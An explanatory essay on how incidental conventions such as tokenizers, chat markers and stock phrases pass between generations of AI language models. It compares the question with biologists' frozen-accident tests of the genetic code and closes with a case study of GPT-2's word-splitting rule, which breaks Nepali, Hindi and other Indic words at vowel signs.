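# Arbitrary early conventions in AI models and whether they become entrenched across generations

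## How features pass from one AI model to the next

Companies and universities build new AI language models partly from old ones, reusing files and code and training on text that earlier models wrote. The new models inherit incidental features along with useful ones, such as a rule for splitting words, the layout of a chat or a stock phrase for refusing a request, any of which could have been different. It takes evidence to tell whether such a feature has lasted because it works or has outlasted the reason for it.

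A *convention* is a feature of a model that could have been different and that other parts of the system come to rely on or copy. A *generation* is one round of building a model that draws on the files, code or outputs of earlier models. *Entrenchment* is the persistence of a convention across generations, whatever the cause. It does not by itself show that the convention was a mistake. One possible cause is a *frozen accident*, in which a convention arises by chance and persists because changing it has become too disruptive. The term comes from the study of the genetic code.

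### How developers build a language model

A large language model continues a passage of text by computing a probability for every piece of text that could come next, picking one, adding it to the passage and repeating the process. These pieces are called *tokens* and are often whole words or fragments of words. The component that cuts text into tokens is the *tokenizer*. The developer fixes the list of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, before training begins. The model represents each token by its number in that list, so number 1,000 might stand for "house" in one model and for a comma in another.

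Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities. In *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a filing under EU law, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text for that model.

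Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training that base model further, answered in two sentences and stopped.

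The further training, called *post-training*, has two main parts. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the developer collects prompts with example answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers, using the same next-token rule as before. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates several complete answers, or *rollouts*, to each prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the better-rated answers more probable. The score may come from a program that checks a mathematical result, or from a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

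SFT trains the model to reproduce, token by token, text written by a person or another model, including the writer's habits. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model on its own text, so a habit spreads only if the model already shows it occasionally and it happens to correlate with good scores. Outside habits can still enter at this stage when another model does the scoring.

### Distillation and synthetic data

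*Synthetic data* is training text written by models rather than people. *Distillation* is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Lambert describes two versions of distillation, which require different things of the student.

In the older version the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities. At each position in a text, training minimises

−Σₖ q(k) log p(k)

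where k runs over every token in the vocabulary, q(k) is the probability that the teacher assigns to token k, and p(k) is the student's probability for the same token. The sum is large when the student gives a low probability to tokens that the teacher rates as likely. The formula makes sense only if token k is the same piece of text for both models, and so this kind of distillation, as Lambert notes, often requires teacher and student to share a tokenizer.

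The newer version needs only the teacher's text. The teacher writes an answer, and the developer splits it into tokens with the student's own tokenizer and trains the student on it as in SFT. Much of the synthetic data used in post-training is made this way. Critics warn of model collapse, a loss of variety when models train repeatedly on model output, though Lambert considers it largely avoidable with good filtering and mixed sources.

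### Four routes of inheritance

Features pass most directly from one model to the next when developers copy files and code. For example, Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its coding model Composer 2.5 by fine-tuning Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A fine-tuned model starts with the original's weights, so it behaves like the original until further training changes it. It ordinarily keeps the tokenizer too, because the weights would be useless if the tokens were numbered differently. Developers also copy datasets. *Tracing the Roots* (2026), a study of the ancestry of 83 post-training datasets, has a separate category for cases where a new dataset includes an older one unchanged.

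A developer can also train a new model on text written by an older one, without reusing the older model's weights. OpenAI declares in a filing that it did not make GPT-6 Astra by modifying or fine-tuning an earlier model, but that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were among the models that generated synthetic data for it. By that account, GPT-6 Astra took no weights from the older models but may have been trained on a good deal of their text. OpenAI also used specialised internal models and third-party models, for instance to produce examples in languages and tasks where other data are scarce.

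A model can inherit features from earlier models through the web even if its developer never chooses a teacher model. People publish text that models wrote, developers collect the pages, and the next model trains on them. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from Anthropic's technical report on Claude 4. The company had inadvertently scraped text that Claude 3 had generated, including invented facts, and an initial version of Claude 4 repeated them.

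The amount of AI-generated text on the web is growing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a sample of 5.1 million pages that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from very few before 2022. The share was 27.5% on the least-connected sites and 11.6% on the most-connected ones. Developers filter and reweight pages before training, so the share in any model's training data could be quite different. Visokay and colleagues conclude that earlier models increasingly shape the conventions and style of newer ones. This is plausible, but their data show only that there is an opportunity for such influence and don't measure its extent.

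The remaining route is compatibility, where a developer gives a new model an old feature so that it will work with tools and interfaces built for earlier models. Most applications wrap a model in code that composes its prompts, processes its answers and calls outside tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the *harness*. If a harness recognises a model's request to run a program by its exact punctuation, a new model that punctuates the request differently will fail in that harness, however capable it is. Its developer may find it easier to train the model on the old format than to persuade every user to rewrite their code. Developers may also keep an old feature for compatibility with training tools. For example, a developer who wants to distil from a particular teacher's probabilities has a reason to adopt that teacher's tokenizer,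 even if another would suit the student better.

### What each route can carry

A model cannot pick up another model's tokenizer from plain text. When a model produces an answer, software converts the tokens back into ordinary characters, which removes the token boundaries. A student model trained on any amount of this text would still split words by its own tokenizer's rules. A tokenizer passes to a new model when developers reuse its file or deliberately match it. Turns of phrase, such as the goblin metaphors that appeared in OpenAI's models, pass easily through plain text, whichever tokenizer the next model uses.

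| Feature | Copied files | Teacher's text | Web text | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Markers that separate the turns of a chat | Yes | Only if the developer leaves them in | Only where someone has posted them | Yes |
| Turn of phrase | Yes, in weights or datasets | Yes | Yes | Only if software looks for it |
| False statement | Yes, in weights or datasets | Yes | Yes | No |

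The table can help explain why two models resemble each other. If their tokenizers are identical down to the last entry, somebody almost certainly copied a file or set out to match one. A shared phrase is much weaker evidence of descent. One model may have been trained on the other's answers, or both may have learned the phrase from the same web pages or from human writers.

### How common training on model output has become

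Some of the best evidence is in documents that developers now have to publish. The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of training content for general-purpose models, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which has a section on synthetic data. OpenAI's summaries partly show which models produced training data for later ones. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) lists GPT-5, the o-series models and the GPT-4 family as sources of synthetic data. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) names GPT-5.4 as a source, and GPT-5.5 was a source for GPT-6 Astra, released less than five months later. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, also lists AI-generated synthetic data.

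None of the three OpenAI filings gives the proportion of synthetic text. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the research group AIAL graded the summary for GPT-6 Astra C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. In an earlier assessment, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL complained that the language about synthetic data in particular was unclear, even though the template has explicit fields for it. The filings therefore show that the practice exists at leading companies, but not its scale.

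Lambert judges that synthetic generation "has largely won" for SFT answers, because strong models now write better answers at scale than most people can. But the leading companies still prize human comparisons between answers, and people still write the hardest problems. Pretraining has also moved towards synthetic text. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes research organisations spending heavily on ever larger collections of web text that models have rephrased, and *It's All Training* (2026) reports models whose pretraining text is entirely synthetic.

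Two groups have tried to map the resulting family trees. Hong and colleagues read the technical reports of 15 model families, published between 2023 and 2025, and manually recorded 2,778 distinct dependencies, some nine steps removed from the finished model. They found that OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was pretrained on text from its predecessor, OLMo 2. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) used an AI agent to search the public documents behind four releases and found 1,060 dependencies in chains of up to eight steps, including some dependencies the developers had not known about. They regard this figure as a lower bound because they could count only documented dependencies.

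Both totals include datasets, as well as models that only graded other models, so they measure how interconnected development has become, not how much behaviour has passed from one model to another. The maps also leave out copied code, because Hong and colleagues excluded the reuse of model architectures for lack of evidence that it affects what a model produces.

One of their findings shows how little control a developer may have over the earlier models that indirectly shape its own. The OLMo 3 team avoided direct use of Meta's Llama models because of the licence. Yet its SFT data included prompts from the OpenThoughts3 dataset. Some of those prompts came from another dataset, Big-Math, whose makers had used Llama 3.1 to rewrite them. A quirk of Llama's wording could have entered OLMo 3 this way without anyone on the team choosing it.

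### Why a feature began and why it has lasted

It is easy to confuse how or why a convention arose with why it has not changed since. An engineer may have had an excellent reason for a rule, such as a shortage of memory that no longer exists, and the rule may survive only because later files depend on it. Another rule may have begun as a whim and survived because nobody has found anything better. Notes and code from the time can show how a convention arose, but not why it persisted. To explain that, one needs to know how much work or disruption a change would cause, or what happened when somebody tried to make one.

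How a feature is inherited also affects how long it persists. A copied tokenizer stays until a developer decides to replace it. But no single decision can remove a phrase that circulates on the web, because a developer who trains it out of one model may collect it again in the next crawl.

A convention can also be arbitrary in its details and useful in its function. The way models answer multiple-choice questions is an example. For *It's All Training*, researchers pretrained two models of 600 million weights on ordinary text, one on English Wikipedia and the other on educational documents. Neither produced valid multiple-choice answers until the researchers had put it through a further stage of training, on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 sample questions. A model of identical design whose synthetic pretraining text already contained answer formats needed no such stage. (It also scored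 11 to 17 points higher than the other two after their extra training, so format was not its only advantage.)

An agreed answer format is useful because a grading program cannot score an answer it cannot read. The usual labels are the letters A to D, but the numerals 1 to 4 would presumably have worked as well if everyone had started with them. Once the graders and sample questions are written for letters, a model that replies with numerals fails the test, which gives letters an advantage they did not have at the start.

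## How biologists test whether the genetic code is an accident

Biologists have the same difficulty with the genetic code, the set of rules by which cells turn genes into proteins. Almost every living thing uses the same rules, and they have barely changed in billions of years. The rules may have lasted because they work well, or because organisms rarely survive a change to them. Biologists have argued about this since the 1960s, and the tests they devised also suit conventions in AI models.

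### The code table and Crick's argument

A protein is a chain of small molecules called *amino acids*. Cells normally use 20 kinds. To make a protein, a cell copies the gene into RNA, a molecule with four chemical letters (U, C, A and G), and reads the copy three letters at a time. Each group of three is a *codon*. Molecules called transfer RNAs match codons to amino acids. Of the 64 possible codons, 61 stand for amino acids and three are stop codons, which mark the end of a protein.

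| First letter | U in the middle | C in the middle | A in the middle | G in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | phenylalanine (U, C), leucine (A, G) | serine | tyrosine (U, C), stop (A, G) | cysteine (U, C), stop (A), tryptophan (G) |
| C | leucine | proline | histidine (U, C), glutamine (A, G) | arginine |
| A | isoleucine (U, C, A), methionine (G) | threonine | asparagine (U, C), lysine (A, G) | serine (U, C), arginine (A, G) |
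| G | valine | alanine | aspartic acid (U, C), glutamic acid (A, G) | glycine |

The letters in brackets are the third letters that code for that amino acid, and an amino acid without brackets is coded for by all four. Codons for the same amino acid are *synonymous* and mostly differ only in the third letter. Chemically similar amino acids also tend to have similar codons. For example, all the amino acids in the first column repel water.

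In *The Origin of the Genetic Code* (1968), Francis Crick argued that the code is the same everywhere because today "any change would be lethal, or at least very strongly selected against". If a cell began to read CUG as serine instead of leucine, every protein with CUG in its gene would change at once, and the cell would need many simultaneous mutations to repair the damage. Early in the history of life, cells made fewer proteins, so a change would have done less harm, and the code became fixed as the number of proteins grew.

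Crick's frozen accident theory explains why the code stays the same, but not why similar amino acids have similar codons. The theory treats the original assignment of codons to amino acids as pure chance only in what Crick called its extreme form. As Seo, Tlusty and Jo point out in *The genetic code at the balance point of error and demand* (2026), whether the code froze is logically separate from whether it began as an accident, because a well-designed code could freeze too.

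There are three main rival explanations for the pattern. The error-tolerance theory holds that natural selection favoured codes in which a misread letter does little damage, because the wrong amino acid resembles the right one. According to the stereochemical theory, amino acids fit physically against their own codons, or against the matching letters on the transfer RNA, and this fit determined which codons stand for which amino acid. The coevolution theory holds that the code began with a small set of simple amino acids, and that as cells evolved ways to make new amino acids from old ones, each new one took over some of the codons of the one it was made from.

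In *Frozen Accident Pushing 50*, Koonin (2017) finds that none of the three accounts fully succeeds. Experiments have shown significant affinity between amino acids and their codons or anticodons (the matching letters) for only five amino acids, all complex molecules that probably did not exist when the code began. Koonin also notes that the accounts are compatible and that each could explain a different stage of the code's evolution.

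### Scoring the code against shuffled codes

Most later work on error tolerance builds on a calculation by Haig and Hurst (1991), in *A Quantitative Measure of Error Minimization in the Genetic Code*. The calculation starts by assigning each amino acid a number. Haig and Hurst mainly used *polar requirement*, a laboratory measure of how strongly an amino acid prefers watery surroundings, which ranges from 4.8 for cysteine to 13.0 for aspartic acid.

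Biologists then calculate how much each possible misreading matters. A codon has nine neighbours that differ from it by one letter. For each neighbour, they square the difference in polar requirement between the amino acids the two codons stand for, so that large changes count disproportionately. The codon UUU stands for phenylalanine, which has a polar requirement of 5.0.

| Misread as | Amino acid | Polar requirement | Squared difference |
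|---|---|---|---|
| CUU | leucine | 4.9 | 0.01 |
| AUU | isoleucine | 4.9 | 0.01 |
| GUU | valine | 5.6 | 0.36 |
| UCU | serine | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| UAU | tyrosine | 5.4 | 0.16 |
| UGU | cysteine | 4.8 | 0.04 |
| UUC | phenylalanine | 5.0 | 0 |
| UUA | leucine | 4.9 | 0.01 |
| UUG | leucine | 4.9 | 0.01 |

The squared differences add up to 6.85, an average of 0.76 per error. The change to serine accounts for more than nine tenths of the total. If UCU stood for aspartic acid instead, that one error would add 64 to the total.

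The score for a whole code is the average over all such errors:

MS₀ = (1/263) Σ (r(c) − r(c′))²

Here c and c′ are two codons that differ by one letter, r is the polar requirement of the amino acid each codon stands for, and the sum runs over all 263 such pairs that do not involve a stop codon. A rule like this that gives every code a score is called a *cost function*. Lower scores are better, and the standard code scores 5.19.

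Interpreting that number requires a *comparison set* of alternative codes. Haig and Hurst kept the stop codons and the 20 groups of synonymous codons in place and shuffled the amino acids among the groups. For instance, phenylalanine might be assigned glycine's four codons. They generated 10,000 of the 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) possible arrangements at random. The random codes averaged 9.41, and only two scored better than the real code.

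Every shuffled code has as many harmless errors as the real one, because the groups do not change. The real code's advantage must therefore come from which amino acids are next to each other. That advantage is mainly for errors in the first and third letters. For errors in the middle letter alone, about 22% of the shuffled codes did better than the real one.

The code's weak tolerance of errors in the middle letter is evidence against the coevolution theory as an explanation for error tolerance. Amino acids that cells make by the same chemical route tend to share a first letter. If these shared routes explained the code's tolerance, errors in the middle or last letter should be mild, because they leave the first letter unchanged. Freeland and Hurst (1998) make this argument in *The Genetic Code Is One in a Million* and conclude that selection is the more likely cause.

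### "One in a million"

Freeland and Hurst first repeated the calculation with a million shuffled codes, of which 114 beat the real one. They then dropped the assumption that all errors are equally likely. Cells misread the third letter most often and the middle letter least. They also tend to confuse letters of similar shape (U with C, or A with G), at least in the first two positions. Freeland and Hurst gave the errors these weights:

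| Kind of error | First letter | Middle letter | Third letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between letters of similar shape | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Between letters of different shape | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |

For UUU, the large change to serine now counts half, and the weighted average falls from 0.76 to 0.59. Across the whole table, the real code scored 2.63, while the shuffled codes averaged 7.63. Only one of the million shuffled codes scored better than the real one, at 2.61.

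The evidence for the weights is thin. Freeland and Hurst took the pattern largely from test-tube experiments on RNA made only of U, and themselves called for better data. Novozhilov and Koonin (2009), in *Exceptional error minimization in putative primordial genetic codes*, used the same weights but acknowledged that newer experiments could be read as showing no bias at the middle letter. Haig and Hurst had already raised a deeper problem. Natural selection improves the accuracy of reading most where errors do most harm, so modern cells may make few middle-letter errors because the code makes those errors harmful. If so, the weights partly reflect the code they are used to test.

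The one-in-a-million result makes pure chance a poor explanation for the genetic code's error tolerance, but it doesn't show that the code is the best available. If the same proportion held across all 2.4 × 10¹⁸ shuffled codes, more than two trillion of them would tolerate errors better than the real one.

### Looking for small improvements

Another approach starts from the real code and tries to improve it. Novozhilov, Wolf and Koonin (2007), in *Evolution of the genetic code*, wrote a program that tried every swap between two blocks of codons, kept the swap that most reduced the effect of errors, and repeated this until no swap helped. When amino acids were compared by polar requirement, the standard code needed nine swaps, while random codes needed 19 on average.

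Of the 300 random codes they treated this way, 81% ended with a lower cost than the real code has now. Half ended lower than the improved version of the real code. Novozhilov and colleagues concluded that the real code is a partly optimised random code, about halfway to a local optimum that is itself only moderately good. They combine selection with Crick's freezing, suggesting that the code stopped improving because each further swap would have disrupted too many proteins.

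"Halfway" refers to the number of swaps. The real code's cost is already 91% of the way from the average random code's cost to the lowest cost on its path, so the remaining swaps would reduce it only slightly.

In reports published with the paper, the reviewers doubted that the swaps resemble anything in evolution. David Ardell wrote that once cells could reliably translate all 20 amino acids, there was almost no chance of two of them trading codons. Allan Drummond pointed out that any code in the set can reach any other in at most 26 swaps, yet some of the program's paths were longer, so the number of swaps is not a true distance. Novozhilov and colleagues accepted that they had used a toy model. Ardell agreed that the model was enough to show that the code is not optimal. Better codes exist a few swaps away, although evolution may have had no way to reach them.

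### How much depends on the measure and the alternatives

The code's rank depends heavily on the property used to compare amino acids. Haig and Hurst tested polar requirement, hydropathy (another measure of how an amino acid behaves towards water), molecular volume, and isoelectric point, which reflects electric charge. Seo and colleagues tested the same four properties against a different comparison set.

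| Property | Shuffled codes that beat the standard code (Haig and Hurst) | How far natural codes fall below the random average, in standard deviations (Seo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Polar requirement | 0.02% | 5.77 |
| Hydropathy | 0.89% | 7.06 |
| Molecular volume | 30% | 5.53 |
| Isoelectric point | 93% | 2.59 |

The standard code does worse on isoelectric point than most of Haig and Hurst's alternatives, yet natural codes do clearly better than the average of Seo and colleagues' alternatives. The cost functions differ somewhat, but the choice of alternative codes probably explains most of the contrast. Seo and colleagues scattered the codons for each amino acid across the table at random. A mistake in a codon's third letter therefore usually changes the amino acid in their codes but usually doesn't in the real code, which gives the real code an advantage on any property one measures.

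The fairer comparison depends on why synonymous codons are grouped together. Novozhilov and colleagues defend keeping the groups intact because the cell's machinery matches a codon's first two letters strictly and the third loosely. On this view, codes without such groups would never have been serious competitors. But if selection for error tolerance helped create the groups, a comparison that holds them fixed leaves out part of selection's effect. Anyone choosing a comparison set has to decide which features of the code could have been different.

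Biologists often measure how similar two amino acids are by counting how often one has replaced the other in the evolution of real proteins. This favours the standard code, because the code itself affects the counts. A replacement that takes one changed letter happens more easily than one that takes two. Novozhilov and colleagues rejected such measures for this reason, even though the standard code scored better on them.

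The effect of a cost function can also depend on the comparison set. An earlier group had found that giving common amino acids more weight improved the code's standing by up to three orders of magnitude. When Novozhilov and colleagues repeated this with alternative codes in which every amino acid kept its original number of codons, the improvement disappeared.

Even squaring the differences can change whether the code counts as optimal. Seo and colleagues checked all 1,159 codes that differ from the standard one by a single reassigned codon. They raised the weight on third-letter confusions between letters of similar shape until none of these codes did better than the standard one. This took a weight of about 4.2 with unsquared differences and about 214 with squared differences. They regard only the lower figure as realistic and conclude that unsquared differences describe the code's evolution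 better.

That conclusion is open to an objection Ardell had raised in 2007, that it is fallacious to use the code to choose the measure by which the code is then judged. If researchers pick a cost function because it makes the code optimal, the code's optimality is not a finding. Because so many choices are open, published studies reach opposite conclusions. Buhrman, van der Gulik and colleagues, in *A Realistic Model under which the Genetic Code is Optimal*, present a calculation in which the standard code comes out optimal. Attie, Sulkow and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic codes optimized as a traveling salesman problem*, used a neural network to search for better codes and found many.

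### Error tolerance that nobody selected

A convention can have an advantage that isn't the reason it exists. Massey (2015) argues in *Genetic Code Evolution Reveals the Neutral Emergence of Mutational Robustness* that the code's error tolerance arose as a by-product of how the code grew. Early codes probably had fewer amino acids and expanded when a cell accidentally duplicated a transfer RNA and the enzyme that loads it with an amino acid. The duplicates would tend to recognise a similar codon and carry a similar amino acid. Similar amino acids would therefore end up with similar codons, as Crick suggested in 1968.

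Massey simulated this growth. Each code started with four amino acids, distinguished only by the codon's middle letter. The first letter then began to distinguish amino acids too, followed by the third. At each step, a new amino acid took over some of the codons of an existing "parent" amino acid. The program picked the new one at random from the unused amino acids within a set chemical distance of the parent, or from all the unused ones if none was close enough. It never selected a code for error tolerance.

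On one measure of similarity, the standard code beat 99.7% of random codes, but more than 25% of the program's codes beat the standard code under some settings of the distance limit. On another measure, based on experiments with altered proteins, the standard code beat 98.6% of random codes, but up to about 18% of the program's codes beat it. When the program always added the most similar remaining amino acid, the resulting code beat the standard code on both measures.

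These results depend almost entirely on the rule that new amino acids resemble their parents. That rule is an assumption, though a biochemically reasonable one, since duplicated enzymes usually act on molecules like those the original acted on. Massey calls the results incompatible with direct selection, which goes too far, because they show only that selection for error tolerance was not necessary. They still weaken the inference from "one in a million" to "selected for this purpose", because codes that grew by duplication would never have resembled a random shuffle.

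### Error tolerance against the demand for amino acids

Error tolerance can't be all that matters, since a code in which every codon meant the same amino acid would be immune to errors and useless. Seo and colleagues therefore added a second cost, which measures how well the number of codons for each amino acid matches the amount that organisms use:

D = Σ f(a) ln( f(a) / p(a) )

Here f(a) is the share of amino acid a in an organism's proteins, and p(a) is its share of the 61 codons that encode amino acids. Leucine has six of these codons, so its p is about 0.098. D is zero when f(a) equals p(a) for every amino acid.

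Researchers scored the codes of 28 species and 28 million random codes on two measures, where lower is better. The natural codes did unusually well on both at once. A computer search for the best compromises between the two traced a curve with a sharp bend, beyond which lowering one score further raised the other steeply. The standard code lay near the bend.

It is less clear that the code adapted to the demand, since proteins may instead have come to contain more leucine because so many codons encode it. Seo and colleagues used direct measurements of protein abundance where they could, which prevents a purely arithmetical match between the code and the demand. But the cell made those proteins with the same code, and the researchers concede that no data can remove the circularity entirely.

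### What happens when the code changes

If Crick's argument is right, changes to the code should be rare and should occur where they do the least damage. The known exceptions fit this quite well. A survey that Koonin cites lists 23 variant codes, each with only one or two reassignments. Many involve stop codons. Reassigning a stop codon affects the ends of some proteins but not the amino acids within them.

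Most of the changes also occur in organisms that make few proteins. Massey lists bacteria that read the stop codon UGA as tryptophan, among them *Nasuia deltocephalinicola*, which lives inside insect cells and has a genome of only 112,000 letters. Several lineages made this change independently. Massey infers that the code can change again when fewer proteins depend on it. However, many of these bacteria have also lost DNA repair genes and have unusual proportions of the four DNA letters, which makes the effect of genome size hard to isolate. Some ciliates, which are single-celled organisms, and some green algae changed their codes without having small genomes.

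The change from leucine to serine imagined above really happened in *Candida* yeasts. They seem to have passed through a long stage in which cells translated CUG as both leucine and serine, so a lineage can sometimes change its code gradually.

The variant codes don't appear to be improvements. Seo and colleagues found that the six in their sample tolerate errors slightly less well than the standard code, and Koonin sees no evidence that any modern change was adaptive.

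Engineered organisms provide more direct evidence. Biologists have recoded bacterial genomes by replacing a codon with a synonym throughout the genes, after which they can give the freed codon a new meaning. Because the genes change along with the code, this avoids much of the disruption that Crick described. The bacteria survive, but Seo and colleagues report that they are measurably less fit, and take this as a sign that little further optimisation was possible once the code had frozen. That inference is shaky, because the lower fitness could come from the thousands of edits to the genes rather than from the new code. Koonin instead emphasises that the bacteria survive at all, which suggests to him that different codes may work about equally well and that the main obstacle is changing from one to another.

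Gene sharing also favors a common code. Microbes often take up genes from other species, and a cell with a different code would misread them. In a 2006 model that Koonin describes, Vetsigian, Woese and Goldenfeld started with many random codes. The codes grew more diverse when organisms could not exchange genes, but only a few codes survived when organisms could. A code can therefore become universal because it is common, even if others would work just as well.

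### Five tests

These studies yield five tests that apply to any convention, each with a known weakness.

| Test | What a result can show | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with random alternatives | If very few alternatives score better, chance alone is a poor explanation for the convention's quality | The rank depends on the comparison set, and a high rank does not reveal what caused it |
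| Improvement by small changes | If small changes lower the cost, the convention is not optimal | An improvement on paper may be impossible to reach, and the result depends on which changes count as small |
| Dependence on the cost function | An advantage that holds under several independent measures is unlikely to be an artefact of one | The convention may have shaped the measures, or researchers may choose the measure that favours it |
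| Explanation by history or by-product | If an ordinary process produces the advantage unaided, nobody need have selected for it | A process that could have produced the convention may not be the one that did |
| Results of changing the convention | Real changes show what switching costs and how well the alternative works | Cases are few and often unusual, and a temporary cost of switching is easy to mistake for a lasting defect |

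To show that a convention is a frozen accident, biologists need evidence that it arose by chance and that changing it would be very harmful. A low rank among random alternatives would support the first claim, though the convention may instead have suited conditions that no longer exist. Only the results of changing the convention test the second claim directly. For the genetic code, the evidence that change is harmful is strong, but the evidence that the original assignments were pure chance is weak, because the code tolerates errors too well for chance to be a likely explanation. Biologists have not settled whether selection or the code's growth by duplication explains this tolerance.

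### Applying the tests to AI models

People choose many AI conventions deliberately, and their notes and code may survive, which makes the historical test much stronger than for the first cells. Comparison with random alternatives is less natural here, because engineers choose among a handful of sensible options. A convention that beats a million absurd alternatives may still be worse than another option the engineers considered. Deliberate choice doesn't guarantee quality either, since a designer may pick a marker or phrase without comparing it with anything.

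AI lineages also copy from one another constantly, much as microbes exchange genes. If ten companies use the same convention, each may have independently judged that it works, or one may have made that judgement and the other nine copied it. Popularity is therefore weak evidence of merit unless we know who copied whom. When models train on one another's text, a phrase can even spread by random drift without having any advantage.

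The greatest difference is that AI developers can build the alternatives, whereas biologists mostly have to use the chemistry of amino acids to estimate how well another code would work. Researchers can train two models that differ in only one convention and compare their performance, as they have done with tokenizers. Such an experiment compares the conventions in new models, but measuring how hard it would be to switch requires changing an existing model, along with the software and data that depend on it.

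These experiments usually compare small models because training at full scale is expensive, and a difference between small models may shrink or grow in large ones. The measure can also be circular, as it was when the genetic code was tested with similarity scores that the code itself had shaped. For instance, a grader written for lettered answers cannot fairly compare letters with numerals.

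## GPT-2's rule for splitting words

OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019 with a short rule for splitting text into words. Hundreds of later models use that rule or a close variant. It suits English but breaks words in Nepali, Hindi, Thai and many other languages at their vowel signs. Researchers have measured the harm, and some developers have corrected the rule, so most of the biologists' tests apply to the rule.

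### Byte-pair encoding

Most current tokenizers build their vocabulary by *byte-pair encoding* (BPE). Philip Gage described the method in 1994 as a way to compress data, according to Raschka's *bpe from scratch*. The algorithm starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often, and joins that pair into one piece wherever it appears. It then repeats the process. Each join is a *merge*, and each merge adds a token to the vocabulary. Three merges shorten "banana bandana" from 14 pieces to six:

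| Merge | Text afterwards | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| None | b·a·n·a·n·a·␣·b·a·n·d·a·n·a | 14 |
| a + n (occurs four times) | b·an·an·a·␣·b·an·d·an·a | 10 |
| b + an (twice, tied with an + a) | ban·an·a·␣·ban·d·an·a | 8 |
| an + a (twice) | ban·ana·␣·ban·d·ana | 6 |

The tokenizer stores the merges and applies them to new text in the same order, so "bandanas" becomes ban, d, ana and s. Developers stop adding merges when the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, which was 50,257 entries for GPT-2. GPT-2's version starts from bytes, the units in which computers store characters, so it can represent any script.

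### Why the tokenizer first cuts text into chunks

Trained on a large body of text, plain BPE would fill part of its limited vocabulary with common phrases such as "of the", and perhaps with separate tokens for "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". A *pre-tokenizer* prevents this by cutting the text into chunks before BPE begins. BPE then merges only within each chunk.

GPT-2's pre-tokenizer is a single line of code, which OpenAI has published. It looks for five kinds of chunk:

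- an English contraction ending, such as 's, 've or 'll
- a run of letters, with the space before it if there is one
- a run of digits, with the space before it
- a run of other symbols, with the space before it
- any remaining spaces

"We've 20 dogs!" therefore becomes "We", "'ve", " 20", " dogs" and "!".

GPT-2's rule causes trouble because of what it counts as a letter. It defines a word as `\p{L}+`, a run of characters that Unicode categorizes as letters. Unicode is the standard that assigns a number and a category to every character in the world's scripts. Nepali and Hindi use the Devanagari script, an *abugida*, in which each consonant carries a built-in vowel and writers attach a sign to change it. Unicode puts most of these vowel signs in a separate category, combining marks (`\p{M}`).

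The word नेपाली (nepālī, "Nepali") has three consonants and three vowel signs. GPT-2's rule splits it into six chunks, one per character, because each vowel sign interrupts the run of letters. A rule that matched runs of letters or marks, `[\p{L}\p{M}]+`, would keep the word whole.

### A limit that more data cannot change

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (*Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, 2026) ran into the problem while building a tokenizer for English and Nepali. The tokenizer used far too many tokens for Nepali. They assumed they had trained it on too little Nepali text, so they twice added more, but the token count barely changed.

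Their proof of why this happened is short. Let |P(s)| be the number of chunks into which the pre-tokenizer cuts a text s, and |T(s)| the number of tokens after BPE. Then

|T(s)| ≥ |P(s)|

Every merge joins two pieces within one chunk. A chunk can shrink to a single token, but it can't disappear or join its neighbour, so there is always at least one token per chunk, whatever the training text or vocabulary size. Counting chunks therefore gives the minimum number of tokens for a language without training a tokenizer. On FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in 204 languages, the minimum for Nepali is 4.67 tokens per word under the letters-only rule and 1.14 when marks count as part of a word.

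A floor matters in practice only if real tokenizers come close to it. Regmi and colleagues therefore trained pairs of tokenizers that differed only in whether the rule accepted marks. All had 65,536 entries and were trained on the same 2,000 MB of text, half of it English. They started with Nepali, then repeated the experiment with four other languages, which they had chosen in advance because the predicted floors were so different.

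| Language | Letters-only floor (tokens per word) | Letters-only tokenizer | Tokenizer that accepts marks | Extra tokens for English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.30 | 3.36 | 1.32 | 1.6% |
| Bengali | 4.65 | 4.73 | 1.50 | 2.2% |
| Nepali | 4.67 | 4.78 | 1.58 | 2.1% |
| Tamil | 6.76 | 6.85 | 1.77 | 2.2% |
| Malayalam | 7.34 | 7.48 | 2.11 | 2.4% |

All five letters-only tokenizers ended within 2.2% of their floors. The corrected ones ended 18% to 67% above their floors, which were much lower, so a larger vocabulary or more text could still improve them.

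The researchers then varied the share of Nepali in the training text from 5% to 95%. The letters-only tokenizer used 1.7% more tokens per word at 5% Nepali than at 95% (4.84 compared with 4.76), while the corrected one used 33.9% more (1.97 compared with 1.47). A team that sees poor results in Nepali will naturally look for more Nepali text, but that text is scarce and would barely help with this problem.

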